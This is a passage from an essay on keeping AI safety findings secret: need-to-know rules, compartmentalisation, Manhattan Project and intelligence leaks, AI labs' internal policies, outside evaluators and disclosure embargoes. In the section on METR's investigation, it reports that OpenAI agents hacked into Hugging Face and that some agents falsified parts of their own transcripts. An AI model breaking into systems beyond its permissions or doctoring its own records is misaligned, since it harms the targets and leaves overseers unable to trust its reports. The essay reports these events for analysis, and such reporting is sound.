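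Salerno and Slepian found that people are less willing to reveal an act that someone has already punished, which indirectly supports the first explanation. But they tested imagined personal secrets, and an ombudsman who can only promise to look into a complaint offers much less than a punishment.

Frederic Whitehurst wrote to his superiors about unsound tests at the FBI's laboratory years before the public learned of them. His complaints might have delayed the disclosure by giving him hope that the laboratory would fix the problems, but they did not prevent it. Two OpenAI employees also reportedly warned internally about poor monitoring, and executives answered by citing the release schedule. An answer like that could make an employee angrier. It would also give her something new to leak, because she could now show that the executives knew.

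## Need-to-know and compartmentalisation

A developer can limit how much an angry employee is able to reveal, whether or not a complaints channel keeps her quiet. Under a need-to-know rule, people get restricted information only if a specific task requires it. Compartmentalisation limits how much each of those people learns by dividing a secret or project into compartments, each open only to a named list of people.

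In the example of the unreleased model, all 60 members of the safety department could open the report on the weakness. A need-to-know rule would exclude the 53 who weren't testing the model or managing the testers. Compartments would then divide the information among the remaining holders. The contractor's engineers would get the steps of the attack and the directors would get the planned release date, but neither group would get both.

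### Who judges the need

In December 2009, President Obama signed an order setting three conditions for seeing classified US government information. An agency must have found the person eligible, she must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she must need the information for her work. Agencies decide eligibility by vetting, which means checking a person's background to judge whether to trust her. One check can cover years of work and thousands of documents, while need-to-know is a separate judgement about one person, one task and specific information. Even the most trustworthy engineer in the safety department doesn't need the attack steps if she works on something else.

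The two judgements can conflict. In 1943 an Army security officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory designing the first atomic bomb, might still have ties to the Communist Party. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, cleared Oppenheimer anyway because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

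A colleague often judges whether someone needs the information. *Access to Classified Information* (1995), a presidential order in the Federal Register, defines need-to-know as a decision made by an authorised holder of the information. A US security handbook on the website The Black Vault makes the holder responsible for confirming a requester's identity, clearance and need.

Someone who holds sensitive information knows what it would reveal but may know little about the requester's work. She also has a stronger reason to refuse than to agree, because she can lose her job for telling the wrong person, while a mistaken refusal harms someone else's project. And people can't ask her for a report they don't know exists.

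The 2009 order is meant to correct for this caution. It directs agencies to make information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions, and it sets penalties for improper classification as well as for disclosure. When lives are in immediate danger, an agency head can tell unvetted people, but must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible.

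People also have to lose access once they no longer need it. The order requires agencies to update their routine distribution lists at least once a year, which would be too slow for many AI findings. A contractor's engineer who finished her tests in February could keep receiving reports until December. Jasmine Wang says she could still open an OpenAI executive's inbox almost a year after asking the company to remove her access.

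Removing someone from an access list stops them from reading anything new, but they still remember what they have read. A developer that wants to know how many people hold the information therefore has to record former readers as well as current ones. It also needs a log of who opened the file, since many people with permission never open it. Even a good log can miss printed copies, as the US Supreme Court's investigators found.

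### Forty people and a secret in four parts

Suppose forty people each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year. If all forty know the whole secret, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, and any leak could reveal all of it.

The developer now divides the secret into four parts and gives each to a separate group of ten. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 33%, because the same forty people are as likely to talk as before. The chance that a particular group leaks its part is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the groups leak independently, the chance that all four do is 0.096⁴, or less than 0.01%.

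But someone has to fit the parts together. If five managers know everything and each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of a full leak rises back to 4.9%. Most of the remaining risk comes from those five people, so adding a sixth manager would increase it far more than adding an eleventh member to any group.

| Arrangement | Chance that some part leaks | Chance that the whole secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
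| Forty people know everything | 33% | 33% |
| Twenty people know everything | 18% | 18% |
| Four separate groups of ten | 33% | under 0.01% |
| The four groups and five managers who know everything | 36% | 4.9% |
| The same, with ten administrators who can open every file | 42% | 14% |

The second row shows need-to-know without compartments. Halving the number of people who know the secret cuts the chance of any leak, which compartments don't do. This matters when a single part of the secret is enough to do harm. For example, if every group knows that the company has found a way to build a certain weapon, dividing up the technical details doesn't hide the fact that the weapon can be built.

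System administrators are a problem because their work gives them access to files they have no reason to read. The table lists them with the same 1% chance of leaking as everyone else. Their real chance may be lower, because they can't let slip something they have never looked at, but a thief who takes over an administrator's account gets all four parts.

A developer can reduce this risk by requiring two administrators to act together to open a restricted file. If each of ten administrators has a 1% chance of being willing to leak, the chance that at least one is willing is 9.6%, while the chance that at least two are is only 0.4%. These figures hold only if the administrators decide independently, and two friends with the same grievance might not.

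The figure for the four groups depends on the same assumption. In the earlier example of a decision that outrages the whole staff, each person's chance of leaking rises to 41% for a year, and the chance that all four groups leak their parts is then 98%. A breach of a shared email system could also expose all four parts at once, so compartments need separate storage as well as separate lists of people.

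The calculation also assumes that an outsider needs all four parts. If any three are enough to work out the rest, the chance of losing the whole secret is 0.3%, even before counting leaks by the managers. If any two are enough, it is 4.8%, about the same as the risk from the five managers. The actual risk may be lower, because leaks to four different people do little damage until someone puts them together.

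People have long worried that a secret can be inferred from its parts. Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) quotes Groves's memoir on how intelligence services assemble secrets from published fragments. US classification rules account for this by letting agencies classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new. A developer dividing up its own finding has to check what each part reveals, because an engineer who knows only the release date may easily guess which model has the weakness.

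Some outsiders can work out a secret without any leaked information. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists visiting the United States asked to tour the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, and alarmed security officers tried to find out who had told them about the bomb. The scientists replied that they had deduced it, according to the historian Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

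In 1942, the Navy didn't want to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. According to Wellerstein, it was overruled by Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's early uranium research. Bush argued that the press was already speculating about uranium, so it might be better to bring scientists whose reliability was in doubt into the project, where an oath and observation would discourage them from talking. He thought the government might eventually have to do this with almost every physicist in the country who knew the subject.

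His approach makes more sense for someone already close to the answer than for someone who has only heard a rumour, because a briefing would confirm the rumour.

### Groves's rules and Klaus Fuchs

When the Army took over the bomb project, it compartmentalised almost everything. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, workers could receive only the information their jobs required. Managers organised staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army also split up factory blueprints, had contractors make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but misleading account of what they were making.

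Information could pass between compartments only by agreement. In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer settled what information the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos could exchange. Their agreement named the people who could share it, set the procedures they had to follow, and excluded subjects such as the timetable. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

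Los Alamos itself was more open. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted that its senior scientists hold weekly colloquia because he thought they needed these meetings to solve the hardest problems. In a 1943 memo, he tried to find a middle course between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and the strict limits Groves preferred.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. He worked on uranium enrichment before joining the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in August 1944. He studied the implosion method used in the "Fat Man" bomb and calculated how much energy an explosion would release. He also attended the first nuclear test, according to the Nuclear Museum.

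Need-to-know could not have stopped Fuchs from learning how the bomb worked, because his job required it. His colleagues would not have shut him out either, since the news that he was a spy completely surprised them, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Only vetting could have kept him out. The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case* recounts that people knew he was a communist even before he reached England as a refugee in 1933.

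Secrecy may have made that vetting worse. The New Statesman (2019) suggests that British officials failed to investigate Fuchs properly partly because they didn't know how important his role was. People who vet a holder therefore need to know roughly what information he will hold, but not the technical details.

The hunt for Fuchs ran into the same difficulty. American and British codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages describing his meetings with a courier, and investigators compared the clues and narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and one other physicist. But the codebreaking was so secret that prosecutors could not use the messages in court, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. The investigators had to get him to confess. Even a list of two suspects may be of limited use if the evidence behind it has to stay in its compartment.

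The New Statesman concludes that compartments hindered the Allies without protecting the most important secrets. This is a little too harsh, because compartments may have limited the damage from other spies. Soviet sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories also passed on technical information, but the National Counterintelligence Center considers the spying at Los Alamos the most useful to Moscow. This fits the forty-person example, in which people who see the whole secret account for most of the risk. But the bomb's design might have been the most valuable information whatever rules the other laboratories followed.

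Most of the leaks the project's security staff traced were less dramatic, and usually happened because someone had been careless or hadn't understood the rules. Compartments also limit the damage from such accidents, since someone who mentions their work in a bar can give away only the part they know.

### Sharing more after 2001, then less

The 9/11 Commission made the strongest official criticism of need-to-know. By March 2000, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had learned that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have the two men put on a watchlist until August 2001, the month before the attacks. Late that August, an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search for one of them, because she believed the rules kept intelligence work apart from criminal cases. The commission found that she had misunderstood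 the rules.

In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission argued that need-to-know rests on the false assumption that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also noted that agencies penalised staff for sharing too much but rarely rewarded them for sharing. It wanted agencies to replace need-to-know with a culture of "need-to-share".

The criticism applies well to AI findings whose importance depends on another team's work. But hindsight makes the right recipient look obvious. Before the attacks, officials handled far more reports than anyone could read, and if every report had gone to everyone, important ones would still have been missed.

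Wider sharing also gave leakers more to take. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks more than 250,000 messages between American diplomats. She could read them because the State Department had put them on a network that the military also used. She had no evident need for most of the messages from embassies in Europe or Latin America. A stricter rule would have done little harm to the Army's work and might have prevented much of the leak.

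Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed how system administrators' broad access can undermine compartmentalisation. He had worked as an administrator for NSA contractors, and such staff could move through much of the agency's network to keep it running. In response, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that administrators would need a second person for sensitive tasks and that the agency would cut their number by about 90%. Those measures limit access but don't address Snowden's motive, which was his objection to the NSA's surveillance programmes.

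Ten years later, the same weakness appeared at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit there, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had told him to stop, but that some had failed to report all they knew. The access logs could have helped others catch him only if someone had checked them and acted.

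The inspector general also criticised the unit for giving its technical staff classified briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The briefings made it harder for colleagues to tell whether Teixeira had a reason to look at a document. Employers can explain why secrecy matters, as Halevy suggests, without sharing the secret information itself.

Each of these cases shows how much one person can take when the owner of the information vets him and then stops checking what he needs to see. The cases don't show how often people with broad access leak. Well over a million Americans held top-secret clearances when Snowden left the NSA, and nearly all of them gave nothing to the press.

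### How AI organisations restrict their own staff

AI safety groups tried formal secrecy rules before the largest companies publicly did. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, decided to keep most results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its researchers worried that their insights might also help others build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict years in advance which ones would.

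MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped people think. Some researchers had held back from exploring ideas because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues before deciding whether to publish it. Because it restricted sharing outside the organisation and not within it, the policy limited what outsiders learned but could increase what colleagues told each other.

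Conjecture, an AI safety company, also restricted information within the organisation. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public. Named individuals can know about a secret project, specified groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Each restricted project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely.

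To add someone to a secret project, a member first asks the project leader and then tells all the other members, who can object. A coordinator settles disagreements and can veto anyone. This is stricter than letting one person who knows the secret decide whom to tell. When people leave a project, the company moves their names to a separate list of those who still know about it. Project leaders review the lists every quarter.

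Conjecture justified these rules with the same formula as the forty-person example. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all thirty people do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. The company gave no evidence for the individual percentages, so the calculation shows how quickly the risk could grow but not how large it was.

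The coordinator knows every secret, which puts him in the same position as the five managers. Conjecture accepted this risk because it wanted someone to resolve doubtful cases and to see what the whole company was working on. It also restricted whole projects instead of single ideas because employees can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred, although this gives each project member more to leak.

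The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI. It expressly excludes facts that would merely harm the company's reputation. This helps guard against calling embarrassing information dangerous, although the company still decides which category a fact belongs to.

OpenAI's version became known as "tenting". Only employees cleared to enter a project's "tent" could see its code and data. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while the company was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff on the project could discuss it in shared office areas. OpenAI kept some of its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection.

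Both McKay's article and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) rely on a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. One source complained that "you either had everything or nothing", meaning that OpenAI had restricted who had access but had not divided up the information they could see. The source added that OpenAI later began to brief people only on what they needed.

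It is hard to tell whether tenting worked. The Information still published a claim in September 2026 about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, the sort of secret that tents are meant to protect. But no one outside the company knows how many people were in that tent, whether one of them was the source, or how many other secrets did not leak.

Much of the published advice for AI companies is about model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth should withstand the best-equipped governments. The report recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems. In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to set out the protection it recommended for its own models.

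Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights would need authorisation from two people. It also limited how much data could leave the systems that held them. Such a limit can slow the theft of an enormous file, but it doesn't protect a safety finding that fits in a paragraph. A developer could secure its weights well and still let 60 people open a report on how to misuse them.

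Anthropic has reversed the need-to-know default for some safety information. Under its October 2026 rule on METR, a tester can speak unless she has a reason not to, instead of needing a reason to share what she knows. This makes her less likely to stay silent out of caution, but protecting the restricted categories depends on how clearly Anthropic describes them.

### Slower work and duplicated effort

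Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start American work on the atomic bomb, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said scientists had failed to see that they could produce enough light uranium for bombs "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Edward Condon, another physicist, who left Los Alamos after a month, compared the policy to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back".

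Compartments can prevent many conversations, as the forty-person example shows. Forty people who know the whole secret form 780 pairs, and any pair can discuss it freely. If the developer splits them into four groups of ten, only 180 pairs can. The other 600 pairs have to go through a manager, who may not notice that an engineer in one group has already solved another group's problem.

Groves later replied that compartments had made the project more efficient, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. His rule was to tell people everything their work required and nothing else, which he thought kept scientists from pursuing questions just because they found them interesting. The rule is easier to apply in a factory, where a manager knows what each job involves, than in research, where a useful fact may come from an unexpected field.

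Neither Groves nor Szilard could measure what would have happened under the other's rules. Szilard weakened his case by claiming that important information gradually leaked between the compartments anyway. If it did, the compartments probably caused less delay than he thought, and they also gave less protection than Groves thought. In September 1945 the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

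Secrecy also makes it harder to find out that an idea is wrong. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes AI safety researchers who treated an idea as too dangerous to share, although it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. They saw little point in searching the literature for an idea they didn't intend to pursue, and nobody else could correct them because they told nobody what it was.

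Beren, who once favoured such rules, would now restrict an idea only if strong evidence shows that it works at scale, that it advances AI substantially, that few people in the field know it, and that it has no particular value for safety. These conditions suit new methods for building AI but not most safety findings. A working attack on a model matters for safety, so the last condition would rule out restricting it, yet publishing the attack before the model is fixed would be reckless. Even if testers have reproduced the attack many times, the complaint about missing feedback still applies to their opinion of how serious it is.

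MIRI acknowledged many of these drawbacks in advance. It expected more difficulty recruiting researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism from outsiders, and it warned that others might waste time rediscovering its results. It adopted the policy anyway because it expected closed discussion to speed up its research overall. MIRI relied on its researchers' reports of how they felt, just as Beren relied on what he saw among colleagues. Neither compared the work of similar teams with and without the restrictions.

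The usual compromise is to let a small group of trusted experts review secret work. Beren objects that the experts would soon have too much to review, and that most insights in a young field come from people not yet recognised as experts. His objection is strongest for open-ended research. A developer that wants a second opinion on one attack can give access to two specialists, and the small added risk of a leak is worth taking to find out whether the testers have misjudged the danger.

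### Resentment and the uses of secrecy

Restrictions can also change how employees feel about each other. Beren reports that access to secret projects became a mark of status in AI safety organisations, and that people who were shut out felt their colleagues didn't trust them. People inside a compartment may feel isolated, as employees in the workplace studies did when they had to hide secrets from colleagues.

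Resentment could undo part of the benefit. Suppose dividing the secret makes each of the forty people twice as likely to leak, raising *p* from 1% to 2%. The chance that some part leaks rises from 33% to 55%, but the chance that all four groups leak is still only about 0.1%. Compartments would still help a developer protecting an attack method that is useless in pieces, but they would hurt one worried about embarrassing headlines.

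Explaining the rules may help. Conjecture told its staff to be open about having a secrecy policy if asked, even though they couldn't reveal what it covered. The company also argued that two organisations with similar rules can talk more freely, because each knows what the other is allowed to repeat. An employee named on a written list doesn't have to guess what she may discuss with the other people on it.

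Leaders can abuse need-to-know rules when those rules let them withhold information without giving a reason. Beren warns that a manager can defend a bad decision by claiming the reasons are too dangerous to share, or keep employees from discussing misconduct with each other. He adds that secrecy rules can be used against whistleblowers. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, British officials found during the war that the Americans used compartments as a convenient excuse for withholding information from them.

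### Risk assessors who lack the facts

The Manhattan Project's leaders kept the bomb secret from most of the people who were supposed to oversee the project's spending. Seven congressional leaders learned of it in 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, and they kept it from nearly everyone else in Congress. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could have stopped the work by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. The Germans probably couldn't have stopped it even if they had known about it.

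Albert Engel, a congressman on the committee that approved the funds, had heard rumours of waste and threatened in February 1945 to oppose the budget. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, refused to tell him what the money was for, but Engel gave way in return for a promise that he could visit some of the outlying sites. He and four colleagues toured the Tennessee plant in May and came back satisfied. A visit a year earlier might have satisfied them just as well, but by May 1945 their objections could have done the project little harm.

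An AI developer can leave its own risk assessors in the same position without meaning to. Suppose the testers know that the attack fails whenever a certain monitoring tool is running, and the sales team has agreed to switch the tool off for one large customer. The testers report a weakness that monitoring covers, and the sales team reports a routine contract change. An assessor would stop the release after seeing both reports, but would probably approve it after seeing only one.

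If five managers already know everything and each person has a 1% chance of leaking, giving her both reports raises the risk of a full leak from 4.9% to 5.9%. The developer has to weigh that increase against the chance that she would catch a mistake nobody else could see. Most of the added risk is avoidable, because she doesn't need the steps of the attack to notice that the monitoring tool will be off.

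Defenders of strict compartments can reply that one trusted inspector is enough. The 2009 order takes this approach to special access programmes, which have tighter limits than other secrets at the same level. An agency head can restrict the outside oversight office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive. This keeps the number of people who know the secret very low, but a single inspector may lack the expertise to recognise a danger or the time to look for one. The inspector also can't ask a specialist on staff for help, because the specialist doesn't have access.

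## Sharing findings with outside evaluators, other companies and governments

An outside organisation can supply specialists that a lone inspector lacks, but it also has staff, suppliers and legal duties that the developer doesn't control. In the example of the unreleased model, telling two of the contractor's engineers also gave access to ten colleagues and three suppliers. Developers therefore usually set conditions on who at the other organisation may read a finding, where they may read it and what they may publish.

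### Keeping a promise of secrecy

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which the recipient promises to keep certain information secret. The recipient's staff can learn from it what is restricted, and the developer can sue if they leak it. But a lawsuit can't make an attack method secret again, and the threat of one does little to prevent accidental leaks.

AI developers' contracts can also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, whose reporters saw one such contract. Technology companies impose similar terms on many of the firms they work with. These terms matter little to a payroll supplier, but an evaluator's job is to tell the public what it found, so a clause that prevents leaks can also stop an evaluator from warning people.

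METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR trains new employees one to one, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. In its policy, METR warns them that a meeting's name can appear on the display outside the room, and that a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even telling someone that METR has no access to a particular model narrows down which models it might have. Staff keep a log of slips and near-misses, which would be useful evidence of how often evaluators make mistakes, but METR gives no figures from it. Apollo Research makes every new project secret by default, and anyone who wants to relax that has to justify it.

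An evaluator with discreet employees can still have insecure computer systems. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), an attacker broke into an app that one of its researchers had put online and stole a key to publicly available AI models. The attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in usage over three weeks. The researcher had no access to developers' secrets. In May, other attackers, who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models, probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in METR's website could have let outsiders read unpublished data, including some sensitive model outputs that METR had put in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it.

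The key was certainly stolen. In the second incident, METR found no sign that the attackers discovered the bug or read any non-public data, so it was an exposure rather than a known leak. But METR holds information from several competing developers, which makes it a more attractive target than its size would suggest. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

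### Six days at OpenAI

A developer can avoid some of these risks by having outsiders work on its own premises and computers. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July 2026, and they began work that evening. According to METR, OpenAI admitted three people: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

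The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They asked for more, and had about 285 by their second visit. To find out what was missing, they sampled the agents' messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimates that these captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

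The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI got this better check of its records by showing more to the same three people. This did not increase the number of people who could leak the information, but each of the three could then have leaked more.

The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts.

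Their agreement listed seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for repairs. A narrow scope protects secrets well because outsiders can't leak information they haven't seen, but it also lets the developer keep them away from its most embarrassing decisions. OpenAI's own report examined why its safeguards had failed, and the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

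*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors study model weights in secure reading rooms like those of intelligence agencies, where visitors surrender their phones and staff check for hidden devices. Such a room would make copying harder but, like any arrangement for working on the premises, couldn't stop people from remembering what they read.

The METR investigators also did much of their writing outside OpenAI's offices. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators' unfinished draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts. This let OpenAI check what left the building, but it also put sensitive text on other organisations' systems.

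### Who decides what the public reads

A developer that reviews a report before publication can remove secrets from it. OpenAI commented on four drafts of the investigators' report between 2 and 24 August. Their initial agreement let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The published report was still 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

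Redaction can remove the steps of an attack from a report and keep the conclusion. It can't stop leaks by people who have already read the full text, and it can remove evidence that a sceptical reader needs. METR tries to help such readers by stating whether a redaction mattered and marking conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on such evidence, some of which METR already had from other work with the company. An evaluator that works with a developer for years therefore ends up knowing more secrets than any one project requires.

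A statement about redactions covers only what the developer removed, so readers can't see what the investigators themselves chose to leave out. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The same pressure exists even when an evaluator controls the final text. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before publication, as notice and without asking for approval. The companies could correct errors but had no veto. But METR had given them the option of dropping out quietly, and it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim to keep good relations.

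OpenAI describes the Hugging Face investigation as independent. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the company had imposed extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for independence. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents. The objection to the terms is fair, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and controlled the redactions. But the investigators reached their own conclusions, and they used their limited leverage to get far more data than OpenAI first gave them.

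There is no public evidence that any of the three leaked what they saw during the visits. Before the October dismissals, OpenAI's security staff reportedly suspected Greenblatt of leaking a different secret, about the design of Astra. He denies leaking it.

### Evaluators with desks and company laptops

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators editorial independence. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve entire reports.

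Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic said it would show evaluators information it considers too sensitive to publish, and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. According to Reuters, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

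Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who decides on publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly question | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Much the same as the second level | METR |

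Granting access in levels lets Anthropic learn how well an organisation keeps secrets before showing it more. But a new evaluator needs Anthropic's approval both to publish its first findings and to move up a level, so an evaluator that wants more access has a reason to soften its criticism.

The developers worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another. The same organisation may evaluate competing developers. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring agents in March 2026, and the organisation did similar work at OpenAI in October. Reuters reported two possible safeguards: company employees could observe the evaluators as they work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time.

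An observer could notice someone photographing a screen, but could also overhear an engineer who wanted to raise a concern in private. Banning evaluators from working for competing companies at the same time would close the most direct route between those companies. However, an evaluator would still remember what she had learned when she moved to the next company a year later, and the ban would spread a small number of experts more thinly.

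Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's commercial ties give it a strong reason to keep Anthropic's secrets, but may also make it hesitate to publish something damaging. A nonprofit with its own funding is freer to criticise, although it also needs the company's permission to work on site.

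### Warning competitors and governments

A developer that finds a way past its own safeguards may suspect that the same method works on other companies' models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

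The agreement lets a company warn its competitors about a weakness before an attacker reaches them, but the company has to tell them what is wrong with its own product. A recipient could use the information to win customers or to learn something about how the sender builds its models. Members can reduce this risk by sending only what others need to test for the weakness. Outsiders don't know how many findings the members have exchanged or whether any have leaked, so they have little basis for judging how well the agreement works.

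Competitors can also examine each other's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic did this and published the results in August 2025. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they also came close to a deal on stress-testing. A rival has the expertise to find serious problems and little reason to overlook them, but it has more to gain from a trade secret than a nonprofit does.

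Governments have had early access for longer. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The UK's institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with its US counterpart. Both governments were authorised to have the results, but the example shows that findings shared with one government can reach another.

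A government official can't promise secrecy as freely as a private evaluator can. A court or legislature may demand documents, and the public can request them under freedom of information laws. American law exempts trade secrets from such requests, but a developer may fail to show that its information qualifies. A developer should therefore ask what a government office could have to reveal before sending it the steps of an attack.

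### Embargoes on software flaws

An embargo is an agreement to keep a finding secret until a set date or event. It is most useful when one flaw affects several companies' products. If one company publishes its fix early, attackers can study it and attack the other companies' customers. An embargo can't bind people who haven't joined it, including outsiders who find the flaw themselves.

The software industry has used embargoes for decades. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published in 2017, warns that secrecy gets harder to keep as more parties join. It therefore favours telling only those who are needed and planning in case the news gets out early.

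The risk of a leak depends as much on how long a secret is held as on how many parties hold it. Suppose each company that knows about a flaw independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each day. The chance of at least one leak then depends on the number of days each company holds the secret, added up across all the companies.

| Arrangement | Total company-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
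| Three companies for 90 days | 270 | 24% |
| Three companies for 90 days, seven more for the last 10 | 340 | 29% |
| Ten companies for 30 days | 300 | 26% |
| Ten companies for 90 days | 900 | 59% |

Adding seven companies at the start raises the risk by about 36 percentage points, while adding them for the last ten days raises it by about 5. Late notice works well for companies that only have to install a fix, but it doesn't help a company that needs three months to design its own.

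The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted much longer than 90 days. These flaws, in the processors of most of the world's computers, could let a malicious program read data it shouldn't have been able to access. Google's researchers reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The companies eventually agreed to go public on 9 January 2018, but did so on 3 January because journalists and security researchers had begun to work out what the flaws were.

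Most of the clues were public. Programmers were making large, unusually urgent changes to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. In late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's chips didn't need one of the changes, which hinted at the cause of the problem. On 2 January The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors. The engineer's message was arguably an accidental leak, but nobody has shown that anyone deliberately broke the embargo. Repairing the flaw meant changing code in public, so the secret would have been hard to keep for much longer even if everyone had been discreet.

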